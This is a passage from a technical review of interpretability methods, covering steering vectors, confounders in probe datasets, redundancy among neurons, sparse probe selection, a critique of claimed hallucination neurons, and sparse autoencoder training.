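A vector can be stable even when the pairs behind it disagree. Suppose the differences all have the same length, each has a cosine of c with the true average, and the rest of each difference is independent noise perpendicular to that average. The average over n pairs then has an expected cosine with the true average of about

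1 / √(1 + (1 − c²) / (n × c²)).

| Cosine of each difference with the true average | Cosine of the average over 10 pairs | Cosine of the average over 250 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

With 250 pairs, even a cosine of 0.2 gives an average that would hardly change if the researcher collected new pairs. But adding that average to a negative input would still move it in a very different direction from the one toward its positive partner. Braun found similar stability in practice. In most datasets, vectors from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs, although many of these datasets were difficult to steer. Getting similar vectors from two halves of a dataset therefore doesn't show that the individual pairs agree.

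High agreement doesn't prove that a vector represents the concept either. In the example with answer letters, if A is always the impatient answer, all the differences are identical and agreement is perfect, but the average mostly represents the letter. If the letters alternate, each difference has a cosine of only 0.45 with the average, although the average represents exactly the concept. Choosing the dataset with higher agreement would therefore be a mistake. Comparing agreement makes sense only after balancing the other properties that could produce it.

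Braun also tried to improve the vectors by adding instructions or worked examples that encouraged the behaviour in one member of each pair and discouraged it in the other. With instructions and no answer filled in, vectors from 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector in most datasets. Yet no type of prompt was clearly better for steering, and depending on the type, steering still moved 29 to 43 percent of test questions the wrong way. One possible reason, given the algebra of pairs, is that an instruction accompanying every positive member adds nearly the same vector to every difference, which raises agreement even if that vector mostly represents the instruction.

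## How is a set of inputs built so that the result belongs to the concept?

A contrast pair cancels whatever its two texts share, but researchers still have to decide what the rest of each text contains and how it varies from pair to pair. They usually either write a template of fixed wording with slots, such as "[city] is in [country]", or search a corpus for real passages that contain the concept.

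### Templates and corpus samples

A template holds length, grammar and surrounding words constant, so they can't vary with the concept. But the result may then apply only to that wording, and researchers seldom state which other wordings it should cover. The wording of corpus passages varies as it does in real use, but the researcher doesn't control it, so any property that is more common around the concept becomes a confounder. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, adds that real passages may overlap with the model's training data and that they provide no baseline to subtract.

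Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much a direction depends on the template used to build it. The concept was evaluation awareness, or whether a model represents that someone is testing it. Noël wrote six wordings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and placed the same tasks inside each. The difference in mean activations between the two sides of a pair gives a direction. Across ten small open models, directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs. Adding tasks would not reduce this dependence on wording, because a single task already gave almost the same direction as the full set.

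The apparent effect of model size also depended on the wording. Researchers score a model by how well such a direction separates test prompts from ordinary ones. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between this score and model size went from 0.94 to −0.82 when Noël changed only the wording for ordinary use. Four models are a very small sample, but each wording gave a similar trend on separate halves of the data. Noël estimates the reliability of a ranking of these models at 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited test items would raise it to 0.021, and unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

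Circuits, the sets of connections that a model uses for a task, depend on the template too. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found that templates for testing how GPT-2 small matches a verb to its subject fell into two groups, whose circuits shared almost no connections. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found using questions about the first entity in a prompt scored 0.93 out of 1 for reproducing Qwen2.5-7B's behaviour, but 0.27 on questions about the eighth entity.

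### Matching, balancing and crossing

Without a single template, a researcher has to control the important properties in another way. Matching pairs each input that has the concept with one that lacks it but has the same value of some property, such as length. Balancing only requires the property to be equally common in both classes. Crossing includes inputs for every combination of concept and property.

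Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed evaluation awareness with the format of the prompt:

| | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from three standard benchmarks | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Original user requests |

Most earlier work compared only the benchmark questions with the original user requests, so format and context changed together. Suppose a unit averages 7 on the benchmark questions, 6 on the rewritten requests, 2 on the dialogue lines and 1 on the original requests. The usual comparison gives a difference of 6. Within each format, evaluation and ordinary use differ by only 1 (7 against 6, and 2 against 1), so format accounts for the other 5. Crossing format with context also makes it possible to check whether the concept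 has the same effect in both formats. If the dialogue lines averaged 1, the difference would be 1 in benchmark format and 0 in free form, and a balanced average of 0.5 would hide that the effect appears in only one format.

Devbunova trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A probe trained on the usual two cells classified 94.5 percent of the rewritten requests and none of the dialogue lines as evaluation. A probe trained on all four cells classified 7.2 percent of the rewritten requests and all of the dialogue lines as evaluation. The first result is good evidence that the two-cell probe tracks format. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect, so the rewriting itself was not the cause. The second result is weaker evidence that the four-cell probe tracks context, because the held-out test prompts came from the same four datasets. The probe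 may have learned to recognise the dialogue dataset and the layout that one language model gave to the rewritten requests.

Length had to be matched separately because the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the user requests had a median of 113. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length ranges and drew the same number of user requests from each range. This matched the two original cells in length, but the dialogue lines were still shorter.

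Researchers can also reweight data they already have. Suppose 90 of 100 true statements mention Europe and 10 do not. Giving each of the 10 a weight of 5 and each of the 90 a weight of 5/9 makes the two groups count equally. This makes the average less precise, because ten statements now determine half of it. With weights w, the average is about as precise as an unweighted average over (Σw)²/Σw² statements.

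| Mention Europe | Do not | Weights | Equivalent number of statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1 and 1 | 100 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.56 and 5 | 36 |
| 99 | 1 | 0.51 and 50 | 4 |
| 100 | 0 | None possible | None |

The last row has an empty cell, and reweighting cannot fill it. This violates what statisticians call positivity, the requirement that the two groups overlap. *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation* (2024) explains that when subjects have no counterparts in the other group, there is no reliable basis for inferring what would have happened to them in that group. The researcher then has to write new inputs or narrow the claim, in this case to statements that mention Europe.

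Positivity also limits how closely researchers can match texts. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) points out that the text determines whether its tone is polite. No polite text therefore has a rude counterpart with the same wording. Researchers have to choose which properties to match and defend that choice.

Crossing the concept with the other properties quickly becomes impractical as the number of properties grows. The concept and ten other two-valued properties have 2¹¹, or 2,048, combinations. Drawing the other properties at random from the same distribution in both classes requires fewer inputs and balances those properties on average.

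### A declared distribution for Python code

Wilam's study applies this idea to OpenCoder-1.5B, a small language model for programming. The aim is to find which of the model's 147,456 neurons respond to each Python construct, such as the "for" loop, which repeats a block of code.

Wilam first listed the properties of the code around a construct, including variable names, nesting, length and nearby constructs, and measured how often each value occurs in 253,398 public Python files. A generator then wrote prompts by drawing the properties at these rates, and it logged every draw. Wilam calls this a declared distribution, because readers can look up which population of prompts a result describes. The generator produces three sets:

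- Set A contains the construct in its role, such as an actual "for" loop.
- Set B contains the same token outside that role, such as "for" in a comment, a string or part of a name. Some constructs share a token with others, and their B sets also include those other uses. The generator tries to give A and B the same mix of nearby constructs.
- Set C is ordinary code, drawn without regard to any construct.

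Wilam recorded each neuron's activation at the token itself. Averaging over set A removes the peculiarities of single prompts. Subtracting the average over set B removes what the token contributes in any role, much as a control task does for a probe. Set C provides the unit of measurement. If σ is the standard deviation of a neuron's activation on ordinary code, its score is

(average over A − average over B) / σ.

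As with correlation, dividing by the spread, σ, makes neurons with different scales comparable. Wilam estimated σ separately for 20 kinds of position, defined by the token's type and which fifth of the prompt it is in, because a neuron's ordinary behaviour differs between these positions. All the neurons' scores together form the construct's profile.

The subtraction assumes that the effects of token and role add up, but one result suggests that they don't add up exactly. The model uses different tokens for "for" at the start of a line and after an indent. When Wilam measured the loop separately for each token, the top 5 percent of neurons overlapped by only 49 percent, although the role was the same. Repeating the measurement with new prompts for one token gave an overlap of about 84 percent. The profile therefore describes a role for a particular token.

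To measure noise, Wilam generated all the prompts for A and B twice. Each construct has eight basic shapes, and the second draw puts the same shapes in new surroundings. The distance between the two profiles, √(2(1 − cosine)), is the construct's noise unit. If the two profiles have a cosine of 0.98, the unit is 0.2. Another profile with a cosine of 0.92 to the first is 0.4 away, or two noise units. This unit leaves out the variation that other shapes would cause, so Wilam calculated confidence intervals by resampling the shapes instead.

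### Nine checks and their results

Wilam's inventory has 206 constructs, and the generator could build prompts for 188 of them. Nineteen of those 188 failed a preliminary check that the same token appears at the measured position in at least 80 percent of prompts. Most of the failures involve symbols, which the model's tokenizer merges with neighbouring characters. The main analysis uses the other 169 constructs.

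This gate is separate from the nine checks of the method, two of which are gates of their own:

| Check | Constructs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do the two draws agree? | 188 | Median cosine of 0.986 |
| How many prompts are enough? | 31 | Median of 56 out of 720 |
| Does prompt length matter? | 31 | Median of 2.4% of neurons affected, more than 5% for eight constructs |
| Does the mixture of properties matter? | 188 | Median shift of 2.34 noise units |
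| Are the intervals wide enough? | 188 | Too narrow for 33 |
| Do A and B have the same nearby constructs? | 8 | No, for all eight |
| Gate: is the profile larger than with shuffled A and B labels? | 31 | None failed |
| Gate: is it larger than the difference between halves of one set? | 31 | None failed |
| Does the minimum allowed σ matter? | 188 | Shift of at most 0.035 noise units |

A profile that fails either gate should not be interpreted. To pass, a profile has to exceed the 95th percentile of the null, and the real profiles were at least six times that threshold. This shows that A and B differ by far more than chance, but not that the construct's role is what differs. The agreement between draws also needs a baseline, because untrained networks with the same architecture reached about 0.71.

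The check of nearby constructs found a confounder that the gates cannot detect. It covered eight statements that contain other code, such as "for", "while" and "with". Under Wilam's limit, the share of prompts containing any given nearby construct could differ by at most 0.15 between sets A and B, but the largest differences ranged from 0.19 to 0.68. Reweighting set B removed the difference for the "for" and "with" statements and moved their profiles by 2.95 and 5.50 noise units, respectively. No weights could remove it for "while", because every prompt in set B contained a comparison such as x > 0, compared with 69 percent of those in set A.

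Changing the mixture of logged properties moved the profile by at least one noise unit for 184 of the 188 constructs. The median shift was 2.34 units, which is a large number partly because the noise unit is small. The original and reweighted profiles remained similar, with a median cosine of 0.91. But the profile depends on the surroundings as well as the construct, and Wilam advises comparing profiles only over the same mixture.

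This is one author's study of one model and one programming language. Wilam lists much that the study did not measure, including how generated prompts compare with real code and how public Python differs from the model's training data, which covers 607 programming languages. The list also includes independent shapes for the second draw, other token positions, longer texts, and parts of the model other than its feedforward neurons.

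A profile may also hold for only one stage of training. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) found that the highest-scoring neurons for all 169 constructs were still changing at the last checkpoint. In the model at 2 trillion training tokens, removing the neurons that had scored highest after 84 billion tokens had no effect distinguishable from removing random ones.

### How many inputs does a probe need?

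It is easy to generate 720 prompts per set for Python, but examples of other concepts can be scarce. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could harm someone, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four language models wrote between 10 and 590 training conversations per probe. The test data covered 14 kinds of conversation, four to six per concept.

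Checkervarty fitted a curve to each probe's scores to find how many conversations it needed to make half of its eventual improvement. The median was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, and 164 for following instructions. But when the training and test conversations were of the same kind, the median was only 7 to 11 for all three concepts. Probes for following instructions needed more data mainly because training on one kind of conversation helped less with the others. A probe trained on one kind scored 0.98 on the other kinds for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for following instructions, where 0.5 is guessing.

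For a new concept with K kinds of conversation and a transfer score of T, Checkervarty estimates that a mixed training set has to be larger than a set of a single kind by a factor of

1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

For instruction following, with six kinds and a T of 0.80, the formula gives a factor of 3, while the measured factor was about 5. The formula is a rough guide to how much data to generate.

These scores measure the probes' accuracy, so a high score doesn't rule out a confounder. The test data exclude some confounders, because all six kinds of test data for instructions and three of the four for harmful replies pair two replies to the same user message. But in some of these kinds, one reply is a refusal from a template, and a probe could score well by recognising the template. High transfer doesn't rule out a confounder either, because one that all the kinds share would transfer too. On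 real conversations, transfer fell to 0.87, 0.75 and 0.59, perhaps because regularities in the generated text had helped the probes, or because real conversations are more varied.

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on only 1 to 10 positive examples, with either an equal number of negatives or all available negatives. Using all the negatives raised the average score of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam emails in Gemma 2 9B (1,750 negatives) and by 0.055 for dishonest answers in Llama 3.3 70B (340 negatives). With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.007 or less.

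Tyagi and Heimersheim did not test for confounders either. Their closest check was to apply the spam probes to text messages. When there were few positives, the extra negatives raised that score by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate by about 3 percentage points, so the benefit may not carry over.

Adding negatives cannot make up for a lack of variety among the positives. If half of all texts have a property, regardless of the concept, the chance that five positives all have it or all lack it is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1/16. Out of 100 such properties, about six would therefore be the same across all five positives, however many negatives there are.

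### What control costs

Designed inputs can differ from those the model normally receives. In Checkervarty's study, probes trained on real conversations of the same kind as the test data scored between 0.99 and 1.00. Those trained on generated conversations levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96, and adding more generated conversations did not close the gap. Results on designed inputs should therefore also be tested on ordinary text, even though this brings back the confounders.

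Inputs written by a language model have regularities of their own. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) cites evidence that such text amplifies biases and differs linguistically from human writing. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) describes faults in word lists that a language model wrote to evoke a concept. A list for "bank" might contain the word itself. The lists for and against the concept might also differ in style, so the resulting vector represents the format.

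Such faults can also hide a confounder. Devbunova had a language model rewrite user requests as multiple-choice questions, and the model sometimes filled in answers. The usual probe classified only 55 to 70 percent of these prompts as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, the probe classified 94 to 95 percent as evaluation, so the stray answers had been hiding its reliance on format.

If the same model writes both classes from equivalent instructions, its style should be similar in both, so a probe is less likely to learn the style instead of the concept. That risk is greater when the model writes only one class. Tyagi and Heimersheim had a language model write additional spam emails but no ordinary ones. Doubling the number of spam emails with synthetic examples helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the probes worse on average,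 perhaps because they learned the generator's style. The test set in Noël's study has a similar imbalance, with synthetic multiple-choice questions in one class and real user requests in the other. On that test set, directions with no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial part of the published scores.

### A checklist for one concept

Suppose a researcher wants to find units that respond to politeness in requests. The most obvious confounder is the word "please", so the design starts by crossing the two:

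| | Polite | Rude |
|---|---|---|
| With "please" | Could you please check this invoice? | Will you please stop stalling and check this invoice? |
| Without "please" | Would you mind checking this invoice? | Check this invoice now and stop wasting my time. |

1. **Define the label.** Have two people rate each request without seeing its cell, and discard the requests on which they disagree.
2. **List the other properties.** These include length, topic, punctuation and whether the request is a question. In the table, both polite requests have six words and both rude ones have nine, so length predicts the label perfectly. Adding "when you can" to the polite requests brings them to nine.
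3. **Draw these properties alike.** Measure their rates in real requests, use the same rates in all four cells, and log each draw. If a language model writes the requests, have it write all four cells.
4. **Vary the wording.** Twenty-five wordings and 20 topics give 500 requests per cell. Calculate the uncertainty over the 25 wordings, because the 500 requests are not independent.
5. **Test the texts without the model.** Train a classifier on length, punctuation and the presence of "please" alone. If it predicts politeness on new requests better than chance, return to step 3.
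6. **Measure noise.** Generate a second set with new wordings, and repeat the analysis with shuffled labels. Keep the units that beat the shuffled labels in both sets.
7. **Compare the cells.** A politeness unit should separate polite from rude requests both with and without "please". A unit that separates the rows instead responds to the word.
8. **Try real requests.** Collect some for each cell and report the four results separately. If rude requests with "please" are too rare to find, limit the claim about real use to the other three cells.

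## Why do so many units carry the same signal, and which ones get selected?

A researcher who follows every step of the checklist when studying politeness may still find 200 units that separate polite from rude requests. All 200 may be valid, because networks often represent one property in many places. The scoring rule then determines which of these units rank highest.

### Where the copies come from

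Some duplication comes from the architecture, because whatever one layer adds to the residual stream usually remains available to later layers. If layer 10 represents politeness along some direction, the same direction will probably still represent it in layers 11 and 12, and neurons in all three layers can respond to it.

Networks also spread features over several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer of a Pythia model that each respond to "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. Each neuron alone is an unreliable detector, but the unrelated phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from other phrases. All three neurons correlate with the label, but none can fully replace the others.

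Near-duplicates are harder to explain. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found many of them in small GPT-2 models, including 105 neurons that respond to the start of a text. This seems wasteful, because one neuron with twice the outgoing weight could replace two. They consider five explanations:

- Training penalises squared weights. One outgoing weight of 1 costs 1, while two of 0.5 cost 0.5 in total, although the second neuron also needs incoming weights, which have a cost of their own.
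- Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, can reward backups. In these models, however, it acts on the output of the feedforward part and not on single neurons.
- Some neurons may be left over from an earlier stage of training.
- The neurons may agree on a common feature and differ on rare ones.
- Each neuron may compute the same feature with its own errors, which partly cancel when the network adds them up.

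Very few of the neurons had nearly identical weights, which the study takes as support for the last two explanations.

Two different neurons can look like copies if they respond alike to common inputs. Suppose both are active on the same 5 percent of tokens, and each is also active on another 0.5 percent where the other is inactive. If activations are simply on or off, their correlation is 0.90, and it rises to 1 in a dataset without the rarer tokens.

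### How much duplication earlier studies found

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, measured duplication in the older language models BERT and XLNet. They treated each of the 9,984 coordinates of a model's embeddings and layer outputs as a neuron. They grouped neurons by a distance of 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between two neurons over about 44,000 tokens, and kept one random neuron from each group. Probes for 11 language tasks did as well on average as with all neurons when 85 percent of BERT's neurons or 92 percent of XLNet's were removed.

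These figures are often better read as a measure of what probes can recover than as a count of copies. The grouping used a distance threshold of 0.7, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.3, or 9 percent shared variance between two neurons. A probe can still recover much of the information in the removed neurons by combining the 1,500 or so that remain. At a stricter threshold, equivalent to a correlation of 0.7, about 95 percent of the groups lay within one layer or adjacent layers, which is consistent with the copying along the residual stream.

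Durrani and colleagues instead trained a probe on all of BERT's neurons and then set all but a fifth of them to zero. For a task about the grammatical role of each word, accuracy was 92 percent with every neuron, 75 percent with the top-ranked fifth and 71 percent with a random fifth. They attribute the high score of the random fifth to redundancy. For parts of speech, the top fifth reached 90 percent and the random fifth only 28 percent. Because they did not refit the probe after removing neurons, the scores reflect how the probe's weight was distributed rather than how much information each fifth contains.

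The overlap between two lists of neurons should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random lists of 100 neurons out of 768 share about 13 on average (100 × 100/768). Antverg and Belinkov ranked neurons for singular and plural by difference in means, and found that the top 100 for Spanish and the top 100 for French had 70 in common. Two random lists of ten from the 348,160 neurons of Gemma 3 4B would almost never share even one, so nearly any overlap there is "significant".

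### What redundancy does to each ranking

When a researcher scores units one at a time, copies take up neighbouring places in the list. Suppose ten units each have a correlation of 0.5 with the label and 0.95 with one another. The correlation of their average with the label is

0.5 × √(10 / (1 + 9 × 0.95)) = 0.51,

hardly better than one unit. Combining just one of them with an unrelated unit whose correlation with the label is 0.3 gives √(0.5² + 0.3²), or 0.58. The ranking puts that more useful unit in eleventh place.

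Probes with an L1 penalty, also known as the lasso, minimise

error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This drives most weights to exactly zero, and researchers treat the remaining units as the selection. If units 1 and 2 are identical, only w₁ + w₂ affects the predictions. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) then have the same error and the same penalty, so nothing in the formula favours one over another.

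Real units are rarely identical, and noise determines which of two nearly equal units is selected. Suppose two units have a correlation of 0.99 with each other and the same true correlation of 0.5 with the label. With 2,000 inputs, their measured correlations with the label will typically differ by about 0.003, which can be enough for one to enter the probe and keep the other out. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved a version of this for two equally good, nearly noiseless measurements of a hidden variable. With high probability, the lasso adds one of the two, each with equal probability, and next adds a weaker but different variable.

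An L2 penalty replaces the absolute values with squares:

error + λ × (w₁² + w₂² + …).

Splitting a weight of w equally over k copies reduces its penalty from w² to k × (w/k)², or w²/k, and no other split gives a smaller penalty. Ten copies that share a weight of 1 therefore get 0.1 each. A single unit with a weight of 0.2 then ranks above all ten, although their shared signal matters five times as much to the prediction.

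Here are the three rules on this example, ignoring the general shrinkage that both penalties cause:

| Rule | Each of the ten copies | Single unit | Top of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.16 | All ten copies |
| L1 weight | 1 for one copy, 0 for nine | 0.2 | One arbitrary copy, then the single unit |
| L2 weight | 0.1 | 0.2 | The single unit, then the copies |

The elastic net combines the lasso and ridge penalties. *A Component Lasso* (2013) cites a proof by Zou and Hastie that the elastic net gives identical columns equal weights, and that the correlation between two columns limits how far their weights can differ. The elastic net therefore tends to keep or drop copies together, which makes it better at revealing a group. It still divides the weight among the copies, so a ranking by weight undervalues large groups.

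### Hallucination neurons in Gemma 3 4B

Gao and colleagues reported that fewer than 0.1 percent of a model's neurons reliably predict whether it hallucinates. They fitted an L1 probe to 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong every time, then kept the neurons with positive weights. In Gemma 3 4B, this left about 35 neurons. A probe on these neurons classified 76.9 percent of new trivia answers correctly, compared with 62.0 percent for a probe on the same number of random neurons.

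The comparison shows that the selected neurons are better than average, but another carefully chosen set might do equally well. The random neurons also did better than the 50 percent expected from guessing, which suggests that the signal is widespread. The size of the selected set depends on a penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the highest sum of the probe's accuracy and the model's trivia accuracy with the selected neurons suppressed.

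Cavus and colleagues repeated the analysis with a fixed penalty on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. They used questions from TriviaQA (general trivia), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web searches). Each probe kept between two and ten neurons, counting those with negative weights as well as positive ones. They therefore tested the selection procedure more than the particular neurons Gao and colleagues found.

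They propose five diagnostics, four of them with a rough threshold for concern. Three of them use a single dataset, and they ran these on Gemma 3 4B:

| Diagnostic | Cause for concern | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected one | More than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Average overlap between fits on resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
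| Selected neurons that are also at the top of an L2 ranking | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a highly correlated partner outside the selection. Correlations this strong across hundreds of inputs or more cannot be due to chance. But Cavus and colleagues do not report how many unselected neurons have such a partner, and if most do, almost any selection would leave out highly correlated partners. Some of the correlation may also come from the measure, which divides the contributions of all neurons in a layer by the same number, the size of the layer's output.

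A selected neuron's partner may not be a good substitute for predicting the label. If the selected neuron has a correlation of 0.5 with the label and 0.7 with its partner, the partner's correlation with the label could be anywhere from −0.27 to 0.97.

The second diagnostic was to refit the probe on five bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement from the original data. The overlap between two selections is the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one. If two selections of ten share six neurons, their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43, so an overlap of 0.47 means that between six and seven of the ten neurons typically recur.

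The selection is unstable for a claim about specific neurons, but it is far from arbitrary. If every selected neuron had nine perfect substitutes and the choice among the ten were random in each fit, two fits would share about one neuron in ten, for an overlap of about 0.05. Either some neurons are better than their substitutes, or the selections overlap because the resamples reuse the same inputs and therefore much of the same noise. Repeating the selection on new questions could distinguish these explanations.

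A small overlap between the L1 and L2 selections is expected if the features are redundant, because L1 concentrates weight on a few of them and L2 spreads it across many. The overlap would be stronger evidence of redundancy if it were compared with the agreement between two L2 rankings from different resamples. With 348,160 columns, the top ten under L2 may change a lot between resamples even when the penalty stays the same.

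### Did suppressing the neurons matter?

The fourth diagnostic is an intervention. Cavus and colleagues multiplied the activations of the selected neurons by 0 or 2 and measured the share of 500 questions that the model answered correctly, averaged over five random seeds. For comparison, they did the same to random neurons from the same layers.

| Model and questions | Suppressed | Unchanged | Doubled | Random neurons |
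|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.472 | 0.496 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.477 | 0.486 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

They conclude that suppression has a statistically significant effect beyond that of random neurons. However, their significance test compares suppression only with the unchanged model. In Gemma 3 4B, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and suppressing random ones lowered it by 1.4. The one-point difference equals five questions out of 500, and they report no test or margin of error for it. The difference is larger in MedGemma, at 2.7 points, but mostly because suppressing random neurons raised accuracy.

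The direction of the effect is also hard to interpret. Suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy, and so did doubling them, although suppressing neurons that promote hallucination might be expected to raise it. This might be because the selection includes neurons with negative weights, which are more active in correct answers. It might also be because the scoring counts refusals as wrong, so a more cautious model would look less accurate. General damage to the model could also lower accuracy, but Cavus and colleagues did not test its other abilities.

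Testing for a unique location would require control neurons from the same correlated groups as the selected ones. Cavus and colleagues propose such controls but did not use them. Even with these controls, a small effect would not prove a neuron unimportant, because other neurons in its group may compensate for its loss.

### Which claims survive

The evidence for detection holds up fairly well. Probes on a handful of neurons predicted hallucinations in both Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B on all three datasets, although on NQ-Open both models did only a little better than guessing (MedGemma 4B scored 0.61). But the two models belong to the same family, and none of the five diagnostics tests for confounders. For example, questions that a model always gets wrong may differ in topic or rarity from those it always gets right.

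These particular neurons are not a unique set of hallucination neurons, and Cavus and colleagues' fifth diagnostic, which compares selections across datasets, adds to the evidence for this. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four selected neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Yet a probe trained on NQ-Open scored 0.81 on BioASQ, compared with 0.97 for a probe trained on BioASQ. A probe can apparently detect hallucinations in biomedical answers without the neurons selected on BioASQ. The scores and the overlaps partly come from separate runs, so they may not describe exactly the same neurons.

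Neuron 4146 in layer 16 was selected for TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma 3 4B and for BioASQ in MedGemma 4B. Cavus and colleagues calculate that such overlaps would be extremely unlikely if each selection were a random draw from all neurons. Random selection is a weak baseline, however, because some neurons may vary so much that an L1 probe tends to select them for many labels. A fairer comparison would run the same procedure on an unrelated label, such as whether an answer contains a number.

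### Could better inputs separate the copies?

Contrast pairs cancel what the two inputs have in common, but they don't remove redundancy between units. If ten units all add 1 when a statement is false, each has an average paired difference of 1, no matter how well the pairs match. Gao and colleagues' data were already contrastive, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

Tightly controlling the inputs can make units look more alike. Suppose one unit responds to false statements and to chemistry, and another responds to false statements and to sport. Their activations often differ in ordinary text, but they are indistinguishable on a set of matched statements about capital cities, because neither chemistry nor sport appears. Controlled inputs support a claim about the concept, but separating the units requires inputs on which their activations differ, which usually means adding more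 varied text after the controlled experiment.

### What to report instead of a list of neurons

Researchers can report correlated units as a group. They cluster the units without using the labels, as Dalvi and colleagues did, then report the group's score and list its members. SAE latents can also duplicate one another, so they can be grouped in the same way.

Selection frequency shows how much the list of selected units depends on the particular inputs. In stability selection, the researcher fits the L1 probe to many random halves of the data and records how often each unit is selected. If ten units carry the same signal and each fit selects one of them at random, each appears in about 10 percent of the fits, and a threshold of 60 percent excludes them all. In a simulation by Faletto and Bien, ten columns each had a correlation of 0.9 with the main hidden variable, and any one of them would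 have been the best single choice for prediction. But they were selected less often than many columns with weaker signals of their own.

Faletto and Bien address this by counting how often *at least one* member of a group is selected, which gives 100 percent for the ten copies. Large groups have an advantage under this rule. If each of 1,000 unrelated units had an independent 0.1 percent chance of being selected, at least one would appear in 63 percent of fits. Analysts therefore need to compare each group's frequency with its frequency under shuffled labels.

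Some units overlap without forming neat groups. For these cases, Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, compare the subspaces that two sets of units span, meaning all the columns that weighted combinations of each set can produce. Their measure of similarity is

trace(P₁P₂),

where P₁ and P₂ are the matrices that project onto the two subspaces. For two single units, it equals their squared correlation. For larger sets, it ranges from 0 to the size of the smaller set, provided no unit in it is redundant.

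Their example uses two pairs of genes associated with breast cancer prognosis. The pairs share no genes, so their overlap as lists is zero. But the first genes of the two pairs have a correlation of 0.974, and the second genes have a correlation of 0.994. If the first and second genes were unrelated, the similarity would be 0.974² + 0.994², or 1.94 out of 2. Zhang and colleagues would report both pairs, and the two mixed pairs, as alternative models. Merging all four genes into one list would hide that any one of these pairs is enough.

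This measure also needs a baseline. With 2,000 inputs, two unrelated sets of ten units have an expected similarity of about 10 × 10/2,000, or 0.05 out of 10. With 300 inputs, two unrelated sets of 100 units would reach about 33 out of 100, so the sets have to be small compared with the number of inputs.

The most direct way to check for substitutes is to remove the selected units and refit the probe. Gurnee and colleagues recommend repeating this to find important neurons that a sparse probe leaves out because they are redundant in its dataset. If a probe without the nine TriviaQA neurons still scored about 0.81, those nine would not be necessary for detection. A researcher could then report, for example, that a neuron from a group of 40 correlated neurons enters the probe in 95 percent of resamples, that no single neuron does so in more than 12 percent, and that the score barely changes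 until all 40 are removed.

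## Do sparse autoencoders remove the redundancy?

Researchers who cluster correlated neurons must choose how similar two neurons have to be to count as one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns how to combine neurons, without labels, and many researchers hoped that each of its latents would correspond to one feature of the model. Training merges many redundant neurons, but the same training objective also makes latents overlap in new ways.

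### What training rewards

To train an SAE, researchers run a model on a broad corpus and record the activations at one site. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, used 500 million tokens of web text and the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Their SAEs had 65,536 latents, about 28 times the number of activations per token. An encoder turns a token's activations x into latents f, and a decoder turns the latents back into an approximation of x:

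f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one latent. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty that pushes most latents to zero on each token. Training usually keeps every column of W_d at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the columns longer and the activations smaller. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each token.

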